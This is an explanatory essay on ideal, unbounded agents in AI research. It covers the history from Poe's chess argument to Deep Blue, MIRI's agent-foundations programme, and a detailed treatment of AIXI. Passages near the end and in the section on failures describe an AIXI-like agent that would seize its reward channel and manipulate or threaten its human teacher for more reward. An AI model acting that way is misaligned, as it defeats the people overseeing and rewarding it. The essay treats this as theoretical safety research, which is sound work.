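One can defend the study of ideal agents without such a correction term. Yudkowsky and Soares think unbounded analysis is worth doing even if no real machine ever resembles its results, because nobody quite knows what a problem is until somebody can say how a computer of unlimited power would solve it. Yudkowsky calls a program that would need a computer too large to physically exist an *unbounded solution*, and one that runs on a real computer a *bounded solution*. Their favourite example is chess, where a machine defeated a world champion 161 years after a famous argument that no machine could play the game.

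### From Poe to Deep Blue

In the 1820s and 1830s, American audiences paid to watch the Turk, a mechanical figure that sat at a cabinet and played chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside. He based much of his case on watching the figure closely, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. Each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before. Poe wrote that in chess "no step is certain" after the first few moves, and that the opponent's free choices would interrupt any fixed sequence. ExplorePAHistory, a website on Pennsylvania history, reprints the passage.

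Claude Shannon refuted this argument in 1950. A machine doesn't have to predict the next move if it can list every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on to the end of the game. This produces a tree of positions, which is finite because the rules end a game in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine gives each final position the value 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards. A position where it is the machine's turn gets the highest value among the positions that can follow, and a position where it is the opponent's turn gets the lowest. The machine then plays the move that leads to the position with the highest value. Gears could in principle do all this, and the opponent's free will makes no difference because every reply he might choose is already in the tree.

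No real computer can search the whole tree. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each player, there are roughly 30⁸⁰ possible games, a number with 119 digits. So Shannon went on to describe imperfect play, in which the machine looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, for example by counting the pieces.

Programmers spent the next 47 years improving on that. One of their main discoveries was *alpha-beta pruning*. If you know that move A secures at least a draw, and you find one reply to move B that beats you, you can drop B without examining the other replies, because your opponent can choose that one. Pruning reduces the work without changing the value of the best move. To look eight half-moves ahead with 30 options each time, a full search has to score 656 billion positions. With pruning, a program that happens to consider the best moves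 first needs to score only 1.6 million. IBM's Deep Blue combined pruning with special chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, a library of openings and thousands of features for scoring a position. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match.

Yudkowsky concludes that someone with an unbounded solution may still be 47 years from a bounded one, as Shannon was from Deep Blue, but that someone without even an unbounded solution is confused about what kind of work the problem requires. Deep Blue's code would have taught Poe less than Shannon's outline, because the code's complications make the tree search hard to see.

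Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost. A pure machine, he wrote in the Southern Literary Messenger, "would always win", because anyone who found the principle that let a machine win one game would only have to extend it to win every game. He assumed that a real chess machine would play like an ideal one. This is nearly true of Shannon's complete search, which never gets a worse result than the position allows, though that may be only a draw. But the machines people built did lose, and even Deep Blue lost the first game of its 1997 match. Poe's argument is an especially careless use of premise 3, the step from the ideal to the real thing, because he inferred how a real machine would play from an ideal that is out of reach by a factor of more than a hundred digits.

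### A computer the size of Jupiter

In his 2015 account of MIRI's approach, Soares looks for gaps like Poe's in our understanding of AI by asking what we would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. He imagines using a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the goal involves no vague human values. Soares thought nobody knew how to write a program that would do this.

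By contrast, he thought we could solve computer vision by brute force. Imagine an indestructible box that displays a picture with questions about it and scores the answers. The computer treats every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards those that conflict with what the box has done so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the answers with the highest predicted score. The same method would work if the questions were about a conversation. The computer uses the hypotheses only to predict scores, without examining how they work, so the box has to be indestructible. Otherwise, the plan with the highest predicted score might well be to break it open and change the scoring.

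An agent built to make diamonds receives no score, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check their bonds. It must still be able to find them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later that these are disturbances in quantum fields. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call the task of finding the things a goal refers to in a model made of different components *ontology identification*.

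Soares therefore divides the open problems of AI into those we could solve with enough computing power and those we could not solve even then. He expected ordinary AI research to make progress on vision and language, so MIRI chose problems like the diamond-maker.

Several commenters on the post thought that unlimited computing power was a bad place to start. Jacob Cannell argued that it can lead researchers to look in the wrong direction. Someone who plans to simulate an infinite universe on an infinite computer will not think of the trick some video games use to keep the amount of computation independent of the size of the world. Soares answered that one can always leave spare computing power unused, which is true but doesn't address Cannell's concern about where researchers look. Another commenter suspected that the diamond puzzle itself comes from the assumption. Only a computer with infinite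 power could run one true model of the world, down to the smallest particles. A real system would switch between several models of different detail and would need a concept of carbon that carries over between them. The commenter expected AI researchers to solve that problem anyway, because no general intelligence could work without a solution.

Soares's division held up in one respect. He considered vision and language solvable in principle but far from solved in practice, and over the following decade both yielded to larger computers and better learning methods. His expectations for the other problems held up less well. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how her system builds a model of the world at many levels, and expected her to explain the algorithm. He also mentioned that she might not know, because the system is just a big neural network that she trained for a long time.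 Her answer today would be much closer to the second. Current language models can discuss diamond as a gem, as a lattice of carbon or as a problem in quantum mechanics, although nobody first wrote down an unbounded solution. Soares also wanted a system that *reliably pursues* diamond under all these descriptions, and nobody can yet guarantee that for a trained network.

### Concepts, bounds and failures

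A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can provide clear concepts, upper bounds, and examples of failures that limited computing power can't explain. These three benefits rely on the ideal to different degrees.

The concepts rely least on the assumption of unlimited computing power, as with Soares's example of probability theory. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it would be hard to justify confidence in a rule of thumb for chess without first understanding game trees and backtracking. Counting pieces, for instance, is a sensible way to score a position because it helps to estimate the value a complete search of the tree would give, and without the tree "a good position" has no exact meaning.

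Soares and Fallenstein want such concepts for AI because they don't trust testing alone. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One evolved circuit worked by using the tracks on its board as a radio antenna and amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that contained only the features its designers considered relevant would never have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but they argue that this is the wrong order if a mistake can kill people.

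Complete search determines the best result that any player can force from a position. Programmers have carried it out for chess endings with very few pieces by working backwards from every checkmate. In the 1980s Ken Thompson's computer analysis showed that a king and two bishops can usually beat a king and a knight, though it may take 66 moves. Endgame manuals had treated this ending as a draw. This upper bound holds for every player, human or machine, but like Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, it doesn't show how close any particular player comes.

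Specifying an agent exactly makes its failures hard to explain away. Hutter specified AIXI completely, so when others pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that he had meant something else. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* compares such findings to Butler Lampson's 1973 work on how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Lampson worked with theoretical models, and computer security researchers went on to address the problem he had identified. The article also cites Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who found that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, a very simple agent that acts partly at random does better in some situations than the most intelligent deterministic one.

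A proof of this kind shows that one exactly specified agent fails. It applies to a real system only if that system shares the features the proof uses, so the argument again depends on premise 3. According to the article, some experts doubt that approximating AIXI is a promising route to human-level AI, but the formal model is still useful for finding problems that affect whole classes of agents, such as those that maximise a reward from their environment.

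Yudkowsky starts with unlimited computing power rather than small working models because he thinks the algorithms available when he wrote were a poor fit for the behaviour he cared about, such as an agent's reasoning about changes to its own code. He also suggests that stronger agents may have fewer quirks, which would make the ideal agent a better guide to them.

### The cannonball and the simulated successor

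Yudkowsky compares good unbounded analysis to firing a cannonball around a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. At 7.9 kilometres per second, the ball falls 4.9 metres in the first second, and the surface curves away by the same distance, so the ball keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. Nobody could do this with a cannon, but the reasoning explains how an orbit is possible, which a person must understand before they are ready to plan a flight to the moon.

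His counterpart to the cannonball is the *tiling agents* problem, which asks for the simplest agent that would choose to build a successor with the same goals and have good reason to trust it. A trivial solution is for the agent to simulate its successor exactly, calculate everything it will ever do, and build it if the results are good. But an agent that can do this has to be larger than its successor. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, if the agent already knew what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter in any way. This simplification leaves out what needed explaining, which is how an agent can trust something it cannot fully predict.

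Yudkowsky addresses the omission by requiring the agent to approve its successor on the basis of general facts about it, without calculating its individual actions, which makes the problem hard again. An agent that relies on formal proof might try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that its successor's must be too because it reasons in the same way. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument, because a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove that of a successor using the same system. Soares and Fallenstein admit that the obstacle may look like an artefact of formal logic, but they report that much of it carries over to early attempts at reasoning with probabilities. When Yudkowsky described the problem, researchers had worked on it for roughly nine years, only on paper, and he considered their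 best solution partial and unsatisfactory.

Yudkowsky also warns against hiding the hard part in an undefined term. A philosopher might define the ideal chess program as one that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", G. The formulas may look rigorous, but a programmer who tries to implement them will be able to write the code that draws the board and reads the moves, but not the function that calculates G. The same thing happens in theories of agents when someone adds up the effects of an agent's actions on the outside world, then adds a term for all their effects on the agent itself, such as the damage from dropping an anvil on its own head. No one knows how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky's test is to try to write the program, if only in outline on a whiteboard, and he considers it a warning sign if a paper was too easy to write.

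This test catches missing definitions, but a fully defined theory can pass it and still leave out what matters, as d'Alembert's theory of fluids did. Isaac Newton could trust his cannonball thought experiment because he could compare it with the moon. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the moon should fall as far in a minute as a stone near the ground falls in a second, and it does. People who study ideal agents have no similar observation to check their theories against, or at least they disagree about whether they need one.

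### The dispute over experiments

That disagreement became public in August 2025, in the comments on Altair's post *Agent foundations*. Altair writes that being asked what experiments he plans feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He spends his days reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems. He thinks we already know the underlying laws of AI systems (the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms) and have to work out what follows from them. He says he has enough observations from a lifetime among agents and from intensive discussions with other researchers. He compares the field to the theory of computation, and notes that people worked out much of the theory of quantum computers before anyone built one.

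The most detailed criticism came in the reply that also raised the availability of humans and current models. The critic thinks that admirers of elegant mathematics are misled by a selection effect. We hear about the abstract ideas that later turned out to describe the world, but the vast majority never will, and looking like a correct theory does not make a theory nearly correct. Computation may be exceptional in having such a neat definition, since many equally intuitive notions have resisted every attempt to formalise them. The critic also sees no reason to expect a theory of agents to fit the first powerful AI systems if it tells us nothing about humans or current AI, and quotes Soares himself, who expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of kludges with no cleanly separated goal.

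Another participant compares agent foundations to string theory, because both study extreme cases that nobody can test. Altair answers that he studies agency in general, not idealised superintelligence, and that he wants his theory to make testable predictions about present and near-future systems. The participant replies that he would like to see such predictions.

Those who defend Altair's approach point to Alan Turing's machines, Leo Szilard's work on Maxwell's demon and Albert Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. One of them argues that most experiments are forgotten, just as most abstract work is, and that the few great successes of abstract thought account for a very large share of scientific progress. The critic replies that these ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested them and discarded those that failed. Altair thinks the critic has exaggerated his position.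 He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and he intends to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years of work, he doesn't have such a theory, so there is nothing to check yet.

The historical examples help both sides. Altair had described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Another commenter corrected him, noting that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics and that his practical work came afterwards. Even so, the theory in that paper became the foundation of computer science. Szilard examined an imaginary demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to produce useful work without increasing entropy elsewhere. He argued in 1929 that the demon's measurements must increase entropy. Later theorists concluded, by further reasoning rather than experiment,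 that the unavoidable increase comes from erasing the demon's memory.

But Szilard was reasoning from thermodynamics and Einstein from electromagnetism, theories that others had tested for decades. Altair also mentions the nuclear physicists, who got the first chain reactions and explosions mostly right at the first attempt. They had laboratory measurements to calculate with, and even then a gap in their knowledge could be disastrous. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had expected one form of lithium to contribute almost nothing. Researchers in agent foundations have no tested laws to reason from. Altair can reasonably do without experiments while he looks for the right definitions, but he would need experiments, his own or somebody else's, before concluding anything about how a particular AI system will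 behave.

The critic quotes Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who once warned against treating intelligence like a branch of physics. Ngo joined the discussion to say that he now holds a view very close to the one he used to criticise.

### What AI and MIRI did instead

If AI had followed the path of chess, its leading systems would be practical approximations of an ideal that somebody worked out beforehand. Soares saw signs of this in 2015. By his account, the founders of Google DeepMind listed four indications that the time was ripe for work on general AI. One was the completion of a thesis by Shane Legg, himself a founder, that describes how to solve reinforcement learning problems in principle. This suggests that the theory gave the founders confidence, but not that it supplied any part of their systems. Soares adds that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI.

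Today's leading systems are built around large neural networks that learn to predict text, and their designers learned what works largely by trial and error. Their training does draw on older ideals. The score used to train a network comes from probability theory and depends on the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. Further training often uses reinforcement learning, whose textbook problem of maximising expected reward can be solved exactly in small, fully known environments. Contributions from agent foundations are much harder to find in these systems.

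The ideal may still describe language models. A participant in the discussion of Altair's post predicted that, without any special training, they would be reasonably good at an idealised form of prediction that weighs all computable explanations by simplicity. Experiments apparently confirmed this, though the participant calls the connection very loose. If it holds up, it supports Wentworth's describers and is awkward for his designers, because engineers would have come near the ideal without starting from it.

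Even chess programs have departed from Shannon's outline. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, without Deep Blue's hand-made features, but it still searched a tree. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to play at grandmaster level without looking ahead. The network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a program that does search, so its training still depended on tree search even though its play did not.

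MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy work had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its agent foundations team left in 2024 to continue independently. One staff member dissented from the new strategy, arguing that in the longer run MIRI had more to offer through research, including theory that draws on its work on agents.

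None of this refutes unbounded analysis. The programme that Soares called a failure came after it, and MIRI adopted its new strategy mainly because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. By comparison, it took 47 years to get from Shannon's outline to Deep Blue, even though chess has a small board and well-known rules.

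## AIXI and how closely a program can approach it

The most thoroughly studied unbounded solution in AI is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a solution for acting in an unknown world, as Shannon's complete search is for chess, but Shannon's search would finish on a large enough computer, whereas AIXI cannot run on any. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Hutter co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a judgement on his own work, but AIXI is the obvious candidate for an ideal that ever better programs might approach.

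### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI acts, and its environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for instance, a win might bring +1, a loss −1 and every other cycle 0. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can over a lifetime of m cycles.

AIXI assumes only that the environment is *computable*, meaning that some program could work out the observations and rewards from the actions. As in Soares's brute-force approach to vision, every such program is a hypothesis until its output conflicts with what AIXI has seen, and simpler programs get more weight. Defining the weights exactly requires first choosing a *reference machine* U, a universal computer that can run any program, much like choosing a programming language. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing exactly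 that string of bits by tossing a coin ℓ times, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff worked out this method for pure prediction in the 1960s, and it is called *Solomonoff induction*.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

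It is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m means that q, run on U with the actions a_1 to a_m, prints exactly these observations o and rewards r. The last sum therefore adds up the weights of all programs that would produce one complete history, part of it past and part imagined.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
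- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment may do next.
- Each max assumes that AIXI will then choose the best action available, and arg max picks the action that is best now.

Alternating max and Σ is Shannon's tree search, except that a weighted average replaces the opponent's best reply. The weights don't need to sum to 1, because dividing them all by the same number would not change which action has the highest value.

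A toy version has a box with two buttons and only three programs that might be running it. In all three, button A pays 0.5 every time. They differ in button B:

| Program | Length | Share of the weight | What button B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 4/7 | 0 every time |
| 2 | 3 bits | 2/7 | 1 every time |
| 3 | 4 bits | 1/7 | 0 the first time, then 1 every time |

With one press left, A is worth 0.5 and B only 2/7 (about 0.29), so AIXI presses A. With three presses left, it starts with B. It has a 2/7 chance of finding that B always gives 1, for a total of 3. Otherwise it switches to A and gets 1 from the two remaining presses. The expected total is 1.57, against 1.5 for pressing A three times. With ten presses left, AIXI tries B again even after a first 0, because program 3 still has a fifth of the remaining weight. The expected total is then 6.43, against 5 for always pressing A.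 If B gives 0 twice, only program 1 is left, and AIXI presses A from then on.

AIXI has no separate rule for when to explore. It tries B because the information may increase its later reward, and it stops when more information would no longer do so.

### In what sense it is optimal

No other agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. But as Genewein and colleagues point out, another agent can do better in a particular environment. If the box runs program 1, an agent that never presses B earns 5 in ten presses, while AIXI earns 4 because it uses two presses finding out. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg proposed the same weighted average as a measure of intelligence in general, which gives AIXI the highest possible score by definition.

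AIXI also learns quickly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) reproduces Hutter's proof of a limit on the gap between the probabilities AIXI predicts and the true ones. If the shortest program for the true environment is 1,000 bits long, the expected sum of the squared gaps is at most about 693, even over an endless life, so the gaps eventually shrink towards zero. The guarantee covers only the consequences of actions AIXI actually takes.

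Hutter added that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his introduction to the theory, presents AIXI as having no adjustable parameters, and in 2012 he called it "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as the limiting case of agents that reason by Bayesian updating over larger and larger classes of hypotheses. This specifies what grows along the sequence, but each agent in it is also an ideal, because it plans perfectly with the hypotheses it has. The description therefore leaves open whether programs on ordinary computers can approach AIXI.

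### Can a program approach it?

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent is useless as a guide to practical research unless it is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approach it through a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although there may be no way to tell whether they have settled yet. Turing's halting problem, for example, is limit-computable. A program can guess whether another program will stop by answering "no", running it, and changing the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct.

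No program computes AIXI exactly. If one did, someone could write an environment that runs the program alongside the agent. This environment would give no reward while the agent does what the program predicts, and full reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would gradually learn that its current behavior brings no reward. The environment is also one of AIXI's hypotheses, and it never loses weight because all its predictions come true. Eventually, AIXI would expect more reward from changing its behavior than from continuing. It would then do something the program didn't predict, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI.

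Hutter's original definition isn't limit-computable either, partly because of how it treats death. Some programs stop printing after a while, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. With an endless horizon, the definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. AIXI would therefore choose a reward of 0.01 followed by zero reward forever over a reward of 1 followed by death. Having to check that a future never ends also makes AIXI harder to approximate. Leike and Hutter repair the definition by counting all rewards, including those the agent receives just before it dies.

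The remaining difficulty is ties between actions. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.7, and a program estimates their values with more and more computation. Its estimates might be 0.69 and 0.68 at first, then 0.697 and 0.699, then 0.6999 and 0.6998. A program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate may switch between the two forever. Either action would be equally good, but the program cannot determine that they are tied.

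If the program instead keeps its current choice unless another action leads by more than 0.01, it will eventually stop switching and settle on an action whose value is within 0.01 of the best. Leike and Hutter use a similar idea to prove that for every reference machine and any tolerance ε, there is a limit-computable policy whose value is always within ε of the repaired AIXI's. The tolerance can even shrink to zero over the agent's lifetime.

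Like the noisy chooser, the program can perform almost as well as AIXI without behaving like it, because it may forever take an action that is very slightly worse than AIXI's. Their strict proof that AIXI is not limit-computable covers only the original definition with an endless horizon, on specially constructed reference machines. For the repaired definition, their bounds leave open whether a program could settle on AIXI's exact actions, but nobody has shown that one can.

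Limit-computability also gives no bound on how quickly the program's guesses approach the truth. If the possible error could be calculated at each stage, the program could stop once its guess was good enough, and near-optimal policies would be fully computable. Leike and Hutter prove that on some reference machines they aren't. Someone running an AIXI program on such a machine therefore can't calculate what another year of running would gain, whereas an engineer can calculate the gain from doubling a code's block length.

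*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a cruder way to get close to AIXI's score. Suppose that rewards count for 10% less with each cycle. The cycles after the first 44 then carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a program that stores AIXI's actions for the first 44 cycles in a table, and repeats a single action afterwards, gets within 0.01 of AIXI's score on a scale from 0 to 1. With four possible combinations of observation and reward per cycle, the table has about 10²⁶ entries.

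Altair's list of numbers below pi therefore has an exact counterpart in programs whose scores come as close to AIXI's as one likes. But these programs are look-up tables of the kind Altair wants his theorem about agent structure to exclude, and no general method can fill them in.

### A different AIXI for every reference machine

The definition of AIXI does not specify a particular reference machine. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits to each program. Switching machines therefore changes each weight by a limited factor, and a predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence outweighs the difference.

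An agent lacks this protection because it may never collect the evidence. In an extreme example, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual weighted mixture as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight and the usual mixture 1%.

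As long as AIXI does nothing, both parts predict the same observations, so experience never changes the 99% probability that any other action brings no reward forever. Any other action is therefore worth at most about 0.01, and AIXI does nothing if that yields more. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. The machine is fairly close to the original one, since it can run each of the original's programs with only seven extra bits.

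The damage extends to simple tasks. If AIXI gets a reward for every bit it predicts correctly, a suitable dogma can make it get only every third bit right, while tossing a coin would get half right. If it cares only about the next reward, no threat of hell can deter it, and it predicts well. Measured with the usual reference machine, an AIXI with such a dogma can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence score. Conversely, there is a reference machine under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds the *Gödel prior*, which stops AIXItl, Hutter's scaled-down version with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

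Pareto optimality gives no protection, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Any two different policies choose different actions after some shared history. One computable environment leads them to that point, then gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second 0. Another does the reverse. So neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is true, but the same is true of an agent that always presses button A.

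Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both substantial and independent of the reference machine, although they think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. *Asymptotic optimality* means that an agent eventually does as well as possible in every computable environment. No agent can meet the strict form of this criterion. A weaker form requires only that the average shortfall go to zero. AIXI fails to meet this too, but an agent called BayesExp meets it by exploring more. To do so, BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the weaker criterion by walking into a trap it cannot escape, where doing as well as possible is easy because the agent can achieve almost nothing.

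All this complicates the premise that an ideal agent can be defined. Altair already accepted several ideals, one for each kind of constraint. But even with no constraint on computing power, there is a different AIXI for each reference machine, and some of them do nothing for their entire lifetime.

One response is to look for a natural reference machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring the machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Genewein and colleagues suggest the more practical remedy of training a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible and letting the data shape its prior. That would produce a sensible agent, but the definition of the ideal would then depend on what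 counts as interesting.

Restricting the environments also helps. In *ergodic Markov decision processes*, where an agent can always get back to any situation, even a dogmatic agent eventually becomes optimal if it looks further and further ahead. A wrong belief about what is behind a door does no lasting harm if the agent will eventually find it worthwhile to look and can come back out. The real world contains death and other irreversible losses, so the choice of prior matters most when a mistake can't be undone.

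Leike and Hutter built the bad machines specifically to make AIXI behave stupidly. Their results show that the definition of AIXI doesn't rule out such behavior, but not that an AIXI based on an ordinary programming language would behave this way.

### Approximations and what came of them

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent directly from Hutter's formula, but they had to replace both the planning and the learning. With 4 actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, looking ten cycles ahead means examining 64¹⁰ (about 10¹⁸) futures. Their planner instead samples futures at random, sampling more often from branches that look promising. Its estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows.

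For learning, they replaced the mixture over all programs with *context tree weighting*, a data compression method. It considers only models in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, gives simpler models more weight, and averages over an enormous number of them with little computation. With more computing time, the agent's plans become the best ones according to these limited models, so it approaches a different limit from AIXI, much as the robot with the mistaken map does.

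The agent learned noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought this answered the complaint that his work was only a theory. He also thought that a variant of the agent might be able to learn all the hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s, and that it would be sensational if one algorithm could do so.

In 2015 DeepMind presented a single algorithm that had learned to play 49 Atari games, in many cases about as well as a human tester. Joel Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on the AIXI approximation, co-wrote the paper. But the system was a neural network that learned to estimate how much reward each action would bring, and it used no mixture over programs and no search through possible futures. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that Hutter's theory has not been the main driver of modern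 AI.

Neural networks have since offered another route to the learning half of AIXI. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on data from universal machines. Their method draws a program at random, with shorter programs more likely, and runs it. The network learns to predict the output symbol by symbol, without information about which program is running, using the same kind of score that developers use to train language models. Solomonoff induction achieves the best average score. In practice, researchers have to cut off programs that run too long. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training could in principle take a network to the universal limit, given a large enough network and good enough training.

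They extend the argument to language models. Training a very large network to predict text from the internet can be seen as a limited approximation of the same process, with human writing in place of the output of random programs. To follow AIXI's recipe, one would still have to add planning. They leave open whether today's agent software supplies it or whether models learn to plan implicitly through reinforcement learning. They call their theoretical arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

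Even an ideal agent may not need a separate planner. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, an agent that directly predicts each action's total reward over the next H cycles, in steps of 1/M, without modelling its environment. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent work has shown that the predictor could in principle do most of the difficult work in AIXI. Idealised agents with the same purpose can therefore have different parts, which complicates Altair's plan to define an ideal structure.

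### An agent outside its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at MIRI, explained in *Embedded Agency* (2018) why AIXI may be the wrong ideal for agents in the real world. They contrasted Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Alexei's mind can be larger than the whole game, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, whose mind has to be smaller than her world, is made of the same material as everything else in it, and can be damaged.

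AIXI considers only computable environments. Because AIXI is not computable, none of these environments contains an AIXI agent, either itself or another. If two AIXI agents interacted, each would therefore be in an environment that it had ruled out from the start.

More computing power doesn't obviously fix this. If we give an embedded agent a computer a thousand times as large, the world still contains that computer and everything else. A sequence of ever more powerful embedded agents need not lead to an agent outside its world, just as ever longer ellipsoids never reach the cylinder's ratio of surface to volume. This makes no difference for some tasks, such as chess, where a program can ignore the circuits it runs on, but it matters for an agent that might rewrite its own code or that other agents are trying to predict.

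*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the simplest attempt to put AIXI inside its world. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs whose source it doesn't model. The variant, *joint AIXI*, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as if one program had produced them all. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

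Their results are mixed. In one of the simplest possible environments, the reward always equals the action, so the agent gets 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. There is a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this. This can happen because the predictor also models the actions, and no program can generate this sequence.

The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn every deterministic computable environment that keeps running, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. It is also unknown whether the failure matters in practice, because they assume that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions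 itself.

They think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at MIRI devised in 2015. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. An agent with access to the oracle can include itself among its hypotheses and reason about other agents of its kind. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program that uses random numbers can approach reflective AIXI by successive guesses. No one has shown this for the original AIXI without allowing an error of ε. Genewein and colleagues report that later work extends the theory to several universal agents in the same world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a framework for learning among several agents, still calls AIXI a theoretical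 gold standard for single agents but warns that a bad prior can keep it from ever acting optimally.

These repairs let an agent represent itself, but they don't make it smaller than its world. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself. An agent whose main problem is that it can't think everything through is closer to ideals that account for limited computation, such as bounded optimality.

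### The reward channel

AIXI chooses actions to maximize reward, which a real machine would receive through some physical channel. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and a teacher who rewards it, and he expected the robot to manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He thought it would probably not tamper with its own reward system the way a drug addict does, because it would then die early and lose too much reward, but he referred readers to a paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau for the opposite view.

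Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would intervene in how it gets its reward. Suppose an AIXI-like agent earns 0.7 per cycle for good work and has 100 cycles left. It considers two hypotheses, that the reward is the teacher's honest opinion and that it is whatever number arrives over the wire. Both have made the same predictions so far, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. If it leaves the wire alone, it expects a total reward of 70.

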